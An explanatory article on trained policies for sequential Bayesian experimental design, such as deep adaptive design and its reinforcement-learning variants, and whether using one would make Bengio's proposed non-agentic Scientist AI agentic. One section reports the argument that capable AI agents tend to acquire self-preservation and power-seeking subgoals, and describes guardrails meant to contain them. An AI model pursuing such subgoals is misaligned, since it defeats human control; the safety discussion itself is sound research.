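# Trained policies for choosing sequences of experiments, and whether they put an agent inside a non-agentic scientist AI

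## What are experimental design policies and non-agentic scientist AI?

An experimental design policy is a rule that uses the results so far to choose the settings of the next experiment, such as where to place a sensor, when to take a measurement, or which question to ask. Since 2021, the rule has often been a neural network trained beforehand on simulated experiments. Scientist AI is a proposal by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and colleagues for a highly capable AI system that explains and predicts but has no goals of its own. The two ideas are connected because science requires experiments as well as explanations, and a system that only explains needs something else to choose the experiments.

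### Expected information gain

Design policies grew out of Bayesian experimental design, which the statistician Dennis Lindley pioneered in 1956. *Modern Bayesian Experimental Design* (Rainforth, Foster and colleagues, 2023) lists uses in fields including psychology, physics, neuroscience and engineering. The experimenter wants to learn an unknown quantity, θ, such as the position of a hidden source or the rate at which a disease spreads. The experimenter chooses the settings of the experiment, called the design, ξ, and observes the outcome, y.

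The prior, p(θ), gives the probability of each possible value of θ before the experiment. The likelihood, p(y | θ, ξ), gives the probability of each outcome y for a given value of θ and design ξ. Together they make a simulator. Drawing a value of θ from the prior, picking a design, and then drawing an outcome from the likelihood produces one imaginary experiment. After a real experiment, Bayes' rule multiplies the prior by the likelihood of the observed outcome and rescales the result so that the probabilities sum to one. This updated distribution is the posterior.

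A good experiment leaves the posterior narrower than the prior, and entropy, H, puts a number on that. It is the average of −log p over the possible values, and with logarithms to base 2 its unit is the bit. Eight equally likely hypotheses have an entropy of 3 bits, four have 2 bits, and a certainty has none. The information gain of an experiment is the drop in entropy from prior to posterior. Nobody knows the outcome in advance, so the experimenter averages the drop over all the outcomes that the model predicts, each weighted by its probability. This average is the expected information gain:

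EIG(ξ) = H[p(θ)] − average over y of H[p(θ | y, ξ)]

A yes/no test that halves eight equally likely hypotheses reduces the entropy from 3 bits to 2, a gain of 1 bit. A test of whether one particular hypothesis is true gains the full 3 bits if the answer is yes, which happens one time in eight. Otherwise, seven hypotheses remain and the gain is only about 0.19 bits. The average gain from this second test is about 0.54 bits, so the halving test is the better design even though its largest possible gain is smaller.

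Expected information gain is also called the mutual information between θ and y. It measures how strongly the outcome y depends on the unknown θ, and it is symmetric, so y is expected to reveal as much about θ as θ would reveal about y. An experiment is therefore not worth running just because its outcome is unpredictable. A coin toss is unpredictable, but knowing θ would not help anyone predict it, so its expected information gain is zero.

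These calculations all depend on the experimenter's model. If the prior or the likelihood is badly wrong, the calculation will still return a best experiment, but that experiment may be a poor one. Rainforth and colleagues consider this dependence nearly unavoidable, because choosing an experiment means reasoning about data that nobody has gathered yet.

### Fixed, greedy and whole-series design

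Most investigations involve more than one experiment. In fixed design, which statisticians also call static or batch design, the experimenter chooses every design before seeing any result. In greedy design, the experimenter runs the single experiment with the highest expected information gain, then uses the posterior as the prior for choosing the next one. Huan, Jagalur and Marzouk (2024) explain in *Optimal experimental design* that fixed design lets the experimenter coordinate the experiments but not adapt them to earlier results, while greedy design uses this feedback without planning beyond the next experiment. Greedy design remains popular because it is simple and works when nobody knows how many experiments there will be.

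*Deep Adaptive Design* (Foster, Ivanova and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the weakness of greedy selection with a small puzzle. The puzzle is to place two breakpoints, one at a time, on a line from 0 to 1 so that the three segments are as even as possible. A greedy chooser puts the first point at 1/2, the best place for a single point, and then has to put the second at 1/4 or 3/4, which leaves one segment of 1/2 and two of 1/4. A chooser that plans for both points puts them at 1/3 and 2/3, which makes the segments equal.

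Whole-series design takes the later experiments into account from the start. Here the thing to optimize is a policy, written π, which maps the history (the list of designs and outcomes so far) to the next design. Its score is the total expected information gain over all T experiments:

total EIG(π) = H[p(θ)] − average over histories of H[p(θ | whole history)]

The gains from the separate experiments add up to this total, on average. With eight hypotheses, three tests that each halve the possibilities give 1 bit each and 3 bits in total. Greedy and whole-series design therefore use the same measure, but they differ because a choice made now alters what later experiments can yield, and only the whole-series objective accounts for that. Huan and colleagues describe a fluid study in which the experimenter first chooses the shape of an obstacle to put in the flow and then where on the obstacle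 to put a pressure sensor. A shape that reveals little by itself might still be the right choice if it makes the later sensor reading very informative. For the same reason, the best next design can depend on how many experiments remain, even when current knowledge is the same.

Fixed and greedy design are both special cases of a policy. *Sequential Bayesian optimal experimental design via approximate dynamic programming* (Huan and Marzouk, 2016) formalizes a fixed plan as a policy that ignores the outcomes. The greedy procedure is a policy that calculates only one step ahead. If the model is right, a policy with the best possible score over the whole series can therefore do no worse than either, though finding such a policy may be difficult.

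### Why the calculation is slow, and what it means to amortize it

Even one greedy step takes a lot of computation. The expected information gain is the average of the logarithm of a ratio, p(y | θ, ξ) divided by p(y | ξ). The numerator is the likelihood. The denominator is the overall probability of the outcome, which requires averaging the likelihood over every possible θ for each simulated outcome. With a thousand simulated outcomes and a thousand draws of θ for each, one candidate design takes a million likelihood evaluations. At the convergence rate that Rainforth and colleagues give for the basic nested method, halving the typical error takes about eight times as much computation, compared with four times for an ordinary simulation. Newer estimators achieve the ordinary rate, but the experimenter must still search over designs and, after each result, compute a new posterior before the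 next search.

This wait is harmless in some laboratories but makes the method unusable in others. Foster and colleagues give the example of an adaptive survey of political opinions, where each answer should influence the next question but participants will not wait through a long calculation between questions.

The remedy is to amortize the work, which means doing the heavy computing once, in training, so that each later decision needs only a quick pass through a network. The policy is trained on simulated histories and then used on real ones, and the same network can be used for every participant in a survey. Huan and Marzouk proposed learning a design policy in 2016, but theirs took the posterior as its input, which still had to be computed after every result. The network in deep adaptive design, the method of Foster and colleagues, takes the raw history instead. In one test, a search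 for two hidden signal sources with 30 measurements, it made all the design decisions in 0.0474 seconds, while a conventional step-by-step method took 8,963 seconds (about two and a half hours).

One could try to amortize the greedy procedure by training a network to copy it, but producing the training examples would require running the slow calculation repeatedly. *Amortizing Sequential Experimental Design in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) describes this obstacle while extending amortized design to language models. Deep adaptive design avoids it by training directly on the whole-series objective, which saves computing and removes the greedy procedure's short-sightedness.

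Hedman, Ivanova and colleagues (2025) point out in *Step-DAD* that an amortized policy, which is trained once and then frozen, must work for every history that might arise, and that real data can look unlike anything the simulator produced. They also note that such a policy depends on the model twice, to generate the practice histories and to score them. Their method uses some computing during the experiment to retrain the policy on the data collected so far.

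### Reinforcement learning in brief

Reinforcement learning, which trains a system by trial and error, also uses a rule that maps situations to choices and a score summed over a whole series. *Efficient Neural Clause-Selection Reinforcement* (2025) summarizes the standard vocabulary. An agent interacts with an environment in steps. At each step, the environment is in some state and the agent takes an action. The agent then receives a number, called the reward, and the environment moves to a new state. The return is the sum of the rewards over a run, sometimes with later rewards counted for less. A policy is the rule that maps states to actions or to probabilities of actions. Training adjusts the policy to raise the expected return, so a large later reward can outweigh several small earlier ones.

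Huan and colleagues describe sequential experimental design in these terms. The state is what the experimenter currently believes about θ, plus any relevant physical facts, such as the position of a moving sensor. The action is the design. The reward can be the information gained minus the cost of the experiment, and the expected return is the score for the whole series of experiments. "Agent" here only means whatever takes the actions. It doesn't imply desires or long-term plans, so fitting this mathematics does not settle whether a design policy is an agent in the sense that worries safety researchers.

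### Scientist AI

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) start from that worry in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*. They argue that a capable AI agent is likely to acquire subgoals such as preserving itself and gaining power, because these help with almost any goal, and that no one yet knows how to set an agent's goals to avoid this. Their alternative is a system built to understand the world rather than act on it. They want it to help human scientists, check the actions of other AI systems, and assist research on building still more capable AI safely.

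The 2025 design has two parts. A world model generates theories that would explain the observed data, stated as causes and effects, and weights each theory by its posterior probability. An inference machine then takes a question and a possible answer and returns the probability that the answer is true, averaged over the theories. Suppose two theories fit the evidence equally well, and a drug works with probability 0.9 under one and 0.3 under the other. The system should return 0.6 rather than pick one theory and give an overconfident answer.

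*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) calls the question-answering part the Predictor, replacing the earlier name "inference machine". An Explainer now proposes intermediate statements, somewhat as a person sketches a proof, and the Predictor assigns probabilities to them. Most of the training text is presented as a record that somebody made a claim, so the Predictor has to infer whether the claim is true. A scaffold of ordinary code determines what to ask the Predictor and what to do with its answers, and a guardrail blocks an output or action when the predicted harm is too high. Training must also satisfy consequence-invariance, which means that no signal may reward the Predictor for the effects of its answers on the world.

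Scientist AI is still a design and a research programme, which Bengio and several of his co-authors are developing at LawZero, a nonprofit in Montréal. The 2026 paper sets requirements for the step that turns raw text into attributed claims, but it does not give a finished algorithm for that step.

What makes the Predictor "non-agentic" depends on how an agent is defined. Bengio and colleagues (2025) proposed three "pillars of agency", each a matter of degree. *The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, 2026), LawZero's non-technical overview, uses the same three.

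A system's affordances are the actions it can take, which determine how much it can change the world. A weighing scale can only display a weight, while a language model with internet access can send emails and run code.

Goal-directedness is the capacity to hold preferences about the environment and to favour behaviour that serves them. More exactly, a goal-directed system prefers one outcome to another when all else is equal. A chess program qualifies because it prefers winning to losing. A classifier trained only to give accurate probabilities does not, but the authors say it would if its designers gave one class twice the weight of another. This is a rather weak requirement, since such a classifier does not plan or respond to what happens after it answers.

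Intelligence is the ability to acquire and use knowledge, which includes learning, memory and reasoning. A system can be very intelligent and still do nothing. Bengio and colleagues compare such a system to a person with locked-in syndrome, who may be very intelligent but cannot act on the world.

In 2025 the authors claimed that the dangers they describe require all three pillars, and that removing any one would mitigate most kinds of loss-of-control risk. The 2026 overview says only that removing one substantially reduces the risk. Scientist AI is meant to keep the intelligence, remove goal-directedness and limit the affordances to giving probabilities. It addresses two pillars for redundancy, because agency comes in degrees and one safeguard might be incomplete.

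### The question

A Predictor of this kind does not run experiments. Fornasiere and colleagues state that if two theories fit all past observations equally well, Scientist AI averages over both and has no incentive to find the experiment that would distinguish them. A working scientist would want to run that experiment. Bengio and colleagues nevertheless argued in 2025 that a system that only gives probabilities could still be used to design experiments, and that science would then not need agents trained by reinforcement learning.

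Something outside the Predictor has to use its probabilities to choose experiments. A trained design policy is a natural candidate because it is fast, takes later experiments into account, and is scored using the same probabilities that the Predictor is supposed to supply. But it is also a network optimized to choose actions for their results. The formal safety argument of 2026 covers only the Predictor and leaves the safety of agentic scaffolds built on top of it out of scope. If a network trained to maximize a score over a series of actions picks the experiments, is the whole system still non-agentic, and does the safety argument still cover it?

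## How does deep adaptive design train a policy?

Deep adaptive design trains its policy entirely on simulated experiments, before any real one takes place. Foster and colleagues start from a prior p(θ), a likelihood p(y | θ, ξ) that a computer can evaluate, and a chosen number of experiments, T. Training then repeats these steps:

1. Draw a value θ₀ from the prior. It serves as the hidden truth for one imaginary series of experiments, and the network never receives it.
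2. Give the network an empty history. It returns the first design, ξ₁.
3. Draw an outcome y₁ from the likelihood for θ₀ and ξ₁, and add the pair (ξ₁, y₁) to the history.
4. Give the network the new history to get the next design, simulate its outcome, and continue until the history contains T pairs.
5. Score the whole history by how well it distinguishes θ₀ from other values drawn from the prior.
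6. Adjust the network's weights slightly to raise the score, and start again with a new θ₀.

Each adjustment uses the average over many series. For the search for two hidden sources with 30 measurements, Foster and colleagues made 50,000 adjustments and simulated 2,000 series for each, or 100 million in total.

After training, the weights stay fixed. In a real investigation, a real experiment replaces the simulated outcome, and the last two steps are dropped. A real series couldn't be scored this way because the score requires knowing the true θ. The network returns only designs, so at the end the experimenter still has to compute a posterior for θ by some other method.

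### Why training needs no posteriors

The score in step 5 is used in place of the total expected information gain. The obvious way to calculate that total is to compute a posterior after every simulated experiment and add up the drops in entropy. This would take three billion posteriors for the source search, but the first theorem of Foster and colleagues shows how to avoid computing any of them.

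The total is the average sum of the gains from the separate experiments, each conditional on everything observed before it. According to the theorem, this sum equals a single expression that mentions only the complete history, h_T:

total EIG(π) = average over θ and h_T of [log p(h_T | θ, π) − log p(h_T | π)]

To prove this, let H₀ be the entropy of the prior and H_t the entropy after t experiments. The information gains are H₀ − H₁, H₁ − H₂, and so on up to H_{T−1} − H_T. The intermediate entropies cancel when the gains are added, leaving H₀ − H_T. Bayes' rule then eliminates the final posterior. The posterior probability of θ divided by its prior probability equals p(h_T | θ, π) divided by p(h_T | π), so the logarithm of the second ratio can replace that of the first.

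The first term in the expression is easy to calculate because it is the logarithm of a product of T likelihoods, one for each outcome. The designs add no factor, because the network always returns the same design for the same history. The second term is harder, because p(h_T | π) is the probability of the history averaged over every possible θ. But this average is over the prior, and sampling from the prior takes little compute, whereas sampling from a posterior would require a new round of inference after every experiment.

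### Scoring a history against rivals

To estimate the difficult term, the method draws L more values from the prior, θ₁ to θ_L, known as contrastive samples. They act as rival explanations for a history that θ₀ actually produced. The score compares the likelihood of the history under the truth with its average likelihood under the truth and all the rivals:

score = log [ p(h_T | θ₀) / average of p(h_T | θ₀), p(h_T | θ₁), …, p(h_T | θ_L) ]

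Suppose a history has a likelihood of 0.2 under the truth and 0.1, 0.06 and 0.04 under three rivals. The average of the four is 0.1, so the ratio is 2 and the score is log 2, or about 0.69 nats (the unit for natural logarithms), which equals one bit. If better designs had produced a history with a likelihood of still 0.2 under the truth but only 0.01 under each rival, the score would have been about 1.25 nats. Training therefore favours designs whose outcomes are much less likely under the rivals than under the truth.

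The score cannot exceed log(L + 1). The truth is one of the L + 1 values in the average, so even if the history has zero likelihood under every rival, the ratio is at most L + 1. With 1,023 rivals, the limit is log 1,024, which is 6.93 nats or exactly 10 bits, the information needed to pick one item out of 1,024.

Foster and colleagues call the average of this score the sequential prior contrastive estimation bound. They prove that it never exceeds the true total information gain, that it rises as L grows, and that the gap between the two shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/L. So if the model is right, a policy with a high average score is guaranteed to gather at least that much information.

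Leaving the truth out of the average gives an upper bound instead, but this version has no ceiling. If none of the rivals fits the history, the denominator is close to zero and the ratio becomes very large, which would make training unstable. Foster and colleagues therefore train on the lower bound and calculate both bounds afterwards. The true value lies between them.

In the source search, training used 2,000 rivals, which put the ceiling on the score at 7.60 nats. When Foster and colleagues evaluated the finished policy with 500,000 rivals, they found that its total information gain was between 10.93 and 12.38 nats. Training could still improve the policy despite the low ceiling, presumably because some of the 2,000 rivals fitted some of the histories, and better designs could rule them out. With a loose bound, though, a policy might raise its score without gathering more information.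 The paper also describes a tighter bound, in which a second network proposes rivals that already fit the history well, but the experiments use the simpler version.

### Two ways to find the gradient

Training improves the weights using the gradient, which measures how much the average score changes when each weight changes slightly. The gradient is difficult to compute because the outcomes are random and depend on the designs, which depend on the weights. Foster and colleagues use one method when the simulator is differentiable and another when it is not.

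In the source search, an outcome is a predicted signal plus random noise. The computer can draw all the noise in advance and hold it constant, which is called the reparameterization trick. Each outcome is then a smooth function of the design, and the next design is a smooth function of that outcome. The whole history is therefore a smooth function of the policy's weights, so standard software can differentiate it.

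The calculation accounts for every way a weight affects the final score. For example, a weight can affect the first design, which changes the first outcome, then the second design, and eventually the score. Training can therefore lead the policy to choose a first measurement whose only benefit is to make later measurements more useful.

A yes/no answer breaks this chain. If a survey question changes slightly, the simulated answer either stays the same or flips. The probability of a yes does change smoothly, so training can use the score-function estimator, also called REINFORCE. It multiplies the score of each simulated history by the gradient of that history's log-probability, which makes high-scoring histories more likely. It also needs a second term because the score itself depends on the weights. REINFORCE is standard in reinforcement learning, where it usually adjusts the probabilities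 of random actions. Here the designs are not random, so the gradient comes from how they affect the outcome probabilities.

When there are few possible histories, one can add up the contributions from all of them. Ten yes/no questions have 1,024 possible sequences of answers, and Foster and colleagues trained one policy with this exact sum and another with the score-function estimator. The lower bounds were 4.07 nats for the exact sum and 4.04 for the estimator, a difference within the statistical error. Twenty questions have more than a million possible sequences, so for those they used only the estimator.

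Both methods require continuous designs, such as a position or a time, but many experiments offer a list of options instead. *Deep Adaptive Bayesian Screening* (Lejeune Herman, Strouwen and colleagues, 2026) adapts the method to factor screening, where each run sets every factor to high or low and the aim is to find which factors matter. With 12 factors, there are 4,096 possible settings. The simulator uses the actual high/low settings, but the gradient passes through a smooth substitute for them.

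When Lejeune Herman and colleagues trained policies on the information score alone, some collapsed into choosing the same or nearly the same run over and over. They prevent this with a penalty on large network outputs, which keeps some randomness in the choices during training. When measurements are noisy, repeating a run averages out some of the noise, so their claim that a repeat adds no information is too strong. But repetition is wasteful when few runs are available and most of the factors are still untested.

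### A network that ignores order

The posterior is proportional to the prior times one likelihood for each experiment, and the order of multiplication doesn't matter. Two histories with the same results in a different order therefore lead to the same beliefs, and Foster and colleagues prove that they also have the same best next design.

The design network is built to ignore the order of past results. An ordinary network would have to learn to do this from examples, and 30 results can come in about 10³² different orders. The design network uses a small network called the encoder to turn each pair of design and outcome into a list of 16 numbers. It adds these lists together, so their order doesn't matter, and another small network, the emitter, turns the sum into the next design. The same encoder processes every result at every step. For the source search, the whole policy has just over 5,000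 adjustable weights.

The network also accepts histories longer or shorter than those in training, because a sum can have any number of terms. Foster and colleagues tested the policy trained for 30 measurements on sequences of other lengths, and it still did better than the alternatives.

Order matters when one experiment changes the conditions for the next. In *Deep Adaptive Model-Based Design of Experiments*, Strouwen and Micluṭa-Câmpeanu (2026) train policies for such systems, including a bioreactor in which the nutrients the policy adds in one hour affect the culture's growth in all later hours. Their network therefore receives each result's position in the sequence. In a simulated drug study, removing this information reduced the score by 0.35 nats.

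### A worked example: the selector

The best first experiment can be one that by itself reveals nothing about the quantity of interest. In a small puzzle, two hidden bits, x₁ and x₂, are each equally likely to be 0 or 1, and a hidden selector, k, is equally likely to point to either of them. The experimenter wants to know z, the value of the bit that k points to, and may take two readings from among x₁, x₂ and k. At the start, z is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so its entropy is 1 bit.

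Suppose the experimenter reads x₁ and finds a 1. The selector points to x₁ with probability 1/2, in which case z is 1. Otherwise it points to x₂, and z is 1 half the time. The probability that z is 1 therefore rises to 3/4, and the entropy of z falls to 0.811 bits, a gain of 0.189 bits. Reading x₂ first would gain the same amount. Reading k first gains nothing, because z is still equally likely to be 0 or 1 whichever bit the selector points to. Greedy design therefore starts with x₁ or x₂.

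A second reading cannot make up for this choice. If the experimenter reads k after x₁, half the time k points to x₁, which settles z, and half the time it points to x₂, which is still unread. If the experimenter reads x₂ instead, half the time the two bits agree, which settles z, and half the time they differ, which returns z to even odds. Either way, the two readings together gain 0.5 bits on average.

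A policy that plans for both readings starts with k and then reads the bit that k points to. It always learns z.

| Strategy | First gain (bits) | Second gain (bits) | Total (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy: x₁, then x₂ or k | 0.189 | 0.311 | 0.5 |
| Fixed plan: k, then x₁ whatever k shows | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Planned and adaptive: k, then the bit it points to | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The fixed plan also starts with k but gains only half a bit, because what it does next cannot depend on the result of k. The best strategy must both look ahead and adapt.

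Reading k leaves the probability of z unchanged, but the experimenter must still remember the result. Rainforth and colleagues point out more generally that the experimenter needs to update beliefs about every hidden variable, even when only one quantity is of interest. Otherwise, the experimenter ignores useful information in later choices, and the separate gains may no longer add up to the total.

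The puzzle also shows a limit of the original score, which counts information about every hidden variable. If θ is the full set (x₁, x₂, k), any two different readings give 2 bits about it. All three strategies in the table would get the same score, so training would not favor the one that finds z. Since the target here, z, is a function of the hidden variables, the numerator should be the probability of the history given only z, instead of given every hidden value.

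With this change, the score matches the table. Suppose k points to x₁ and x₁ is 1. Those two readings have a probability of 1/4 overall and 1/2 if z is 1, so the ratio is 2 and the score is 1 bit. Every other history that the best policy can produce also scores 1 bit. For the greedy strategy that reads x₁ and x₂, the ratio is 2 when the bits agree and 1 when they differ, so it scores 1 bit half the time and 0 bits the other half, for an average of 0.5 bits.

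Strouwen and Micluṭa-Câmpeanu prove a bound for targets of this kind. They split the unknowns into a target and nuisance variables, which affect the outcomes but are not of interest. The numerator averages the likelihood over many draws of the nuisance variables, all with the true value of the target. In the puzzle, this is an average over settings of the three bits that give the correct z. The result is still a lower bound on the expected information about the target. But the ceiling of log(L + 1) is no longer guaranteed for each score, because the numerator is no longer one of the terms in the denominator.

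Lejeune Herman and colleagues need no such sampling for their nuisance variables, the effect sizes and the noise level, because their model is simple enough for a formula to average over both exactly. They mainly want to know which factors are active. Their technique for designs chosen from a list would also be relevant to the puzzle, whose three possible readings do not form a continuous range.

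The choice of target can change the best design even in a single experiment. *Optimal experimental design*, by Huan and colleagues, extends expected information gain to any function of the unknowns and finds that the best sensor positions depend on the target. *A layered multiple importance sampling scheme for focused optimal Bayesian experimental design* (2019) gives a simpler example, in which the design is a number from 0 to 1 that trades information about one unknown against information about another. The best design is 1 if the experimenter cares about only the first unknown, and 1/2 if they care about both.

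Greedy design can lose by far more than half a bit. *Near-optimal Bayesian Active Learning with Correlated and Noisy Tests* (2016) constructs a "treasure hunt" in which one test reveals how to interpret a set of others. That test gives no information about the treasure by itself, so the greedy method skips it and works through tests that each yield a little information. A better policy runs the key test first and then finds the treasure by repeated halving. The ratio of the number of tests the greedy method needs to the number the best policy needs grows at least as fast as n/log n, where n reflects the size of the problem. This example was designed to make the greedy method do badly. *Greedy Adaptive Compression in Signal-Plus-Noise Models* (2012) derives conditions under which greedy design is optimal for one family of noisy measurement problems.

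### Results in 2021

Foster and colleagues tested their method on three main tasks. They compared it with fixed plans and with methods that compute a new posterior and choose a new design at every step. The table gives the information gained and the total time spent choosing designs for their method and a step-by-step method. The information figures for the first two tasks are lower bounds.

| Task | Experiments | Deep adaptive design | Step-by-step method |
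|---|---|---|---|
| Source location | 30 | 10.93 nats, 0.047 seconds | 8.78 nats, 8,963 seconds |
| Temporal discounting | 20 | 5.02 nats, 0.090 seconds | 4.45 nats, 25.3 seconds |
| Death process | 4 | 2.11 nats, 0.005 seconds | 2.08 nats, 1,935 seconds |

In the source task, two hidden objects on a plane emit signals that fade with the square of the distance, and each measurement records their combined strength with noise. The trained policy first explores in a spiral. When it detects a strong signal, it takes several measurements close together to locate the source more precisely. A fixed plan has to spread its measurements evenly and gains 8.84 nats of information.

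The trained policy's lower bound is 1.86 nats above even the step-by-step method's upper bound of 9.06 nats. In terms of entropy, that difference is like narrowing the possible source positions to a region about one-sixth the size. Sixteen separately trained networks had an average lower bound of 10.91 nats with little variation, so the result does not depend on a lucky training run.

Planning explains only part of the difference. The step-by-step method did slightly worse than the fixed plan, even though it could adapt. Foster and colleagues suggest that this was partly because its posteriors were approximate. After a few measurements, several separate regions may still be plausible, and a simple approximation can miss some of them. The trained policy avoids this source of error because it never computes a posterior.

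A smaller test isolates the effect of planning. It has one source on a line, with a prior centred on 0, and only two measurements. The problem is simple enough that the greedy choice can be calculated exactly, without approximating the posterior. The greedy method measures first at 0, the most informative single position. But a reading there indicates only how far away the source is, so the method has to pick a side at random for its second measurement. The trained policy measures first at about −0.4 and then searches to the right, where the source lies with a prior probability of about 66%. Its first measurement is less informative, but its two measurements together give more information than the greedy method's two.

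The temporal discounting task, from psychology, measures how much less people value a reward when they have to wait for it. Each question has the form "Would you prefer £R today, or £100 in D days?", and the policy chooses R and D. Questions are most informative when the participant is nearly indifferent between the two offers, and the policy quickly moves towards such questions. The policy gained more information than a specialized step-by-step method and much more than a fixed set of questions written by a human expert, which gained 1.86 nats. The specialized method needed only a little over a second per question, so the trained policy's speed advantage matters less here than in the source task.

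The death process is a model from epidemiology in which healthy individuals become infected at an unknown rate. The policy chooses four times at which to count the infections in a group of 50. Its advantage over the step-by-step method is 0.037 nats of information, about as large as the statistical error, so the evidence on this task supports a gain in speed but not in information. Another step-by-step method took more than seven hours for a single series of experiments.

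All of these results come from simulations. No human participants answered the discounting questions, and no one searched for a physical source. The simulations drew hidden values from the same priors as in training, except in one comparison, where the researchers fixed them. The results show how well the policy works when the model is correct.

### What later methods improved

Newer methods outscore deep adaptive design (2021) on its best-known task, the search for two sources, when there are 30 measurements. *JADAI* (Bracher, Kühmichel and colleagues, 2025) collects the published scores: 10.97 nats for deep adaptive design, 11.73 and 12.31 for two methods based on reinforcement learning, and 12.82 for the paper's own method. That method trains the design policy together with a network that estimates the posterior, so the experimenter also gets an estimate of θ at every step. With only 10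 measurements, deep adaptive design still leads, with 7.97 nats against 6.74.

Other work has relaxed the original requirements. Foster and colleagues needed a likelihood they could evaluate, outcomes that were independent given θ and the designs, and continuous designs. Bracher and colleagues can train a policy from a simulator that generates outcomes, without a formula for their probabilities. Strouwen and Micluṭa-Câmpeanu's bioreactor policy handles experiments that affect one another, and it reduced the typical error in the estimated growth parameters by about 30% compared with the best fixed plan. On a simulated electric motor, a trained policy chose each voltage in 24 microseconds, while a step-by-step method took 7.4 milliseconds.

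The bioreactor study also found that in 10 of 5,000 simulated trials, misleading early readings led the policy to stop adding nutrients. The culture ran out of them, and later measurements provided little information about its growth. The study attributes these failures to insufficient training and reports that a policy trained for longer avoids them.

More training on the same simulator does not help with information that the simulator never included. *Amortized Bayesian Experimental Design with In-Context Knowledge Conditioning* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) shows this with a task that infers a person's preferences from ten comparisons between baskets of goods. A policy trained by deep adaptive design scored 11.52 nats. The researchers then added to its history data from five earlier respondents with similar preferences. This should have helped, but the score fell to 5.16 nats, below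 the 9.05 nats scored by random questions. The policy had never encountered such data in training and could not distinguish them from the current person's answers.

Zhao and colleagues add a separate input for outside information and train a filter to discard whatever conflicts with the current results. With the same number of earlier respondents, their policy improved from 13.46 to 13.93 nats when the respondents were similar and fell only to 13.14 when they were unrelated. The policy uses this information without retraining, whereas Hedman and colleagues adjust their policy's weights during the experiment. But Zhao and colleagues' policy still assumes that the new experiment belongs to the family of experiments simulated in training.

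## When is training a design policy reinforcement learning?

Bengio and colleagues have a plan for science without reinforcement-learning agents. Whether a trained design policy fits that plan depends partly on what counts as reinforcement learning. The term can mean a kind of problem, which is to choose actions step by step to maximize total reward. It can also mean a kind of training, in which the policy tries actions and adjusts to the rewards that follow, without using the inner workings of the environment.

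Choosing a series of experiments is a problem of this kind, whatever method trains the policy. Deep adaptive design usually solves it by differentiating through the simulator, which reinforcement learning does not normally do. Several of its successors use standard reinforcement-learning algorithms.

### States, actions and rewards

Blau, Bonilla and colleagues (2022), in *Optimizing Sequential Experimental Design with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, showed how to turn the task of deep adaptive design into one that any reinforcement-learning algorithm can work on. Their formulation has these parts:

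- The action is the next design, ξ_t.
- The environment is the simulator. It draws the hidden truth, θ₀, once at the start of a series and then returns an outcome, y_t, for each design.
- The state consists of the latest outcome, a summary of the history, and a list of likelihoods. The summary is the sum of encoder outputs from deep adaptive design. The list gives the likelihood of the history so far under θ₀ and under each of the L rivals.
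- The policy receives only the summary and returns a probability for each possible design. The likelihoods are there to calculate the reward. The policy must not have them, because a real experimenter does not know which candidate is the truth.

Formally, this is a hidden-parameter Markov decision process. "Markov" means the current state contains everything about the past that matters for what comes next. The summary helps meet this condition because updating it only requires adding the encoding of the newest result.

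The reward is harder to choose. One option is the drop in posterior entropy, but that would require computing the posteriors that deep adaptive design avoids. Another is to give no reward until the end, then use the contrastive score for the whole history. Blau and colleagues prove that this is correct, but the algorithm must then work out how much each of 30 designs contributed to the score. Giving the running score as a reward after every experiment would count the early experiments repeatedly.

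Their solution is to reward each experiment with the change it makes to the running score. Let S_t be the sum of the L + 1 likelihoods after t experiments. Before any experiment each likelihood is 1, so S₀ = L + 1. The reward is

reward_t = log p(y_t | θ₀, ξ_t) − log S_t + log S_{t−1}

When the rewards for a series are added up, every S cancels except the first and the last:

total reward = log p(h_T | θ₀) − log S_T + log(L + 1)

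This equals the logarithm of the ratio of p(h_T | θ₀) to S_T/(L + 1), the average likelihood under the truth and the rivals. It is the contrastive score that Foster and colleagues use to train their policy.

The earlier example of a contrastive score, which came to 0.69 nats, can be split in this way. Suppose that two experiments produced its history, with these running likelihoods:

| | Truth | Rival 1 | Rival 2 | Rival 3 | Sum | Reward (nats) |
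|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 | |
| After experiment 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 1.6 | 0.22 |
| After experiment 2 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.06 | 0.04 | 0.4 | 0.47 |

The first reward is log 0.5 − log 1.6 + log 4, or 0.22. The second outcome had a probability of 0.4 under the truth, so the second reward is log 0.4 − log 0.4 + log 1.6, or 0.47. The two rewards sum to 0.69.

The ratio S_t/S_{t−1} is the probability of the new outcome averaged over the candidates, with more weight on those that fit the earlier results well. The reward for an experiment is therefore positive when its outcome was more probable under the truth than under this weighted average, and negative when a misleading outcome fits the rivals better.

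Since the rewards add up to the contrastive score, reinforcement learning and simulator gradients optimize the same quantity and would find equally good policies if both worked perfectly. The proof requires all rewards to count equally, which means a discount factor γ of 1. Reinforcement learning often uses a γ between 0 and 1 and multiplies the reward at step t by γ^(t−1). Blau and colleagues used 0.9 or 0.95 in their main experiments because this worked better in practice. With γ = 0.9, the 30th measurement counts only about 5% as much as the first during training, although the final evaluation weights them equally.

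The discount factor γ sets how much later experiments count in the training objective. At γ = 0, only the next experiment counts, and at γ = 1, all experiments in the series count equally. In the selector puzzle, reading k first gains 0 bits and then 1 bit, while the greedy order gains 0.189 bits and then 0.311. The planned order therefore has the higher discounted total whenever γ is above about 0.27. Blau and colleagues trained policies at both extremes to locate one source on a line with two measurements. The γ = 0 policy did about as well as the best greedy strategy, while the γ = 1 policy learned less from its first measurement but more in total. The same algorithm produced a short-sighted policy or one that planned ahead, depending on the objective.

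### Learning from a critic

Blau and colleagues use a critic instead of derivatives through the simulator. The critic is a network that estimates how much reward is still to come if the policy picks a given design in a given situation.

During training, the computer runs the policy on simulated series of experiments and stores every step. Training adjusts the critic to reduce the difference between its estimate for each stored step and the sum of the reward that followed and its estimate for the next step. It then adjusts the policy towards designs for which the critic gives higher estimates. This update uses derivatives of the critic, so the simulator does not have to supply any. A further proof shows that the critic can be trained on values of θ drawn from the prior, so this method needs no posteriors either. After training, the policy works without the critic.

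This lets the simulator contain steps that have no useful derivative, such as picking the largest of several numbers. It also lets the designs come from a list, which deep adaptive design could not handle in its original form.

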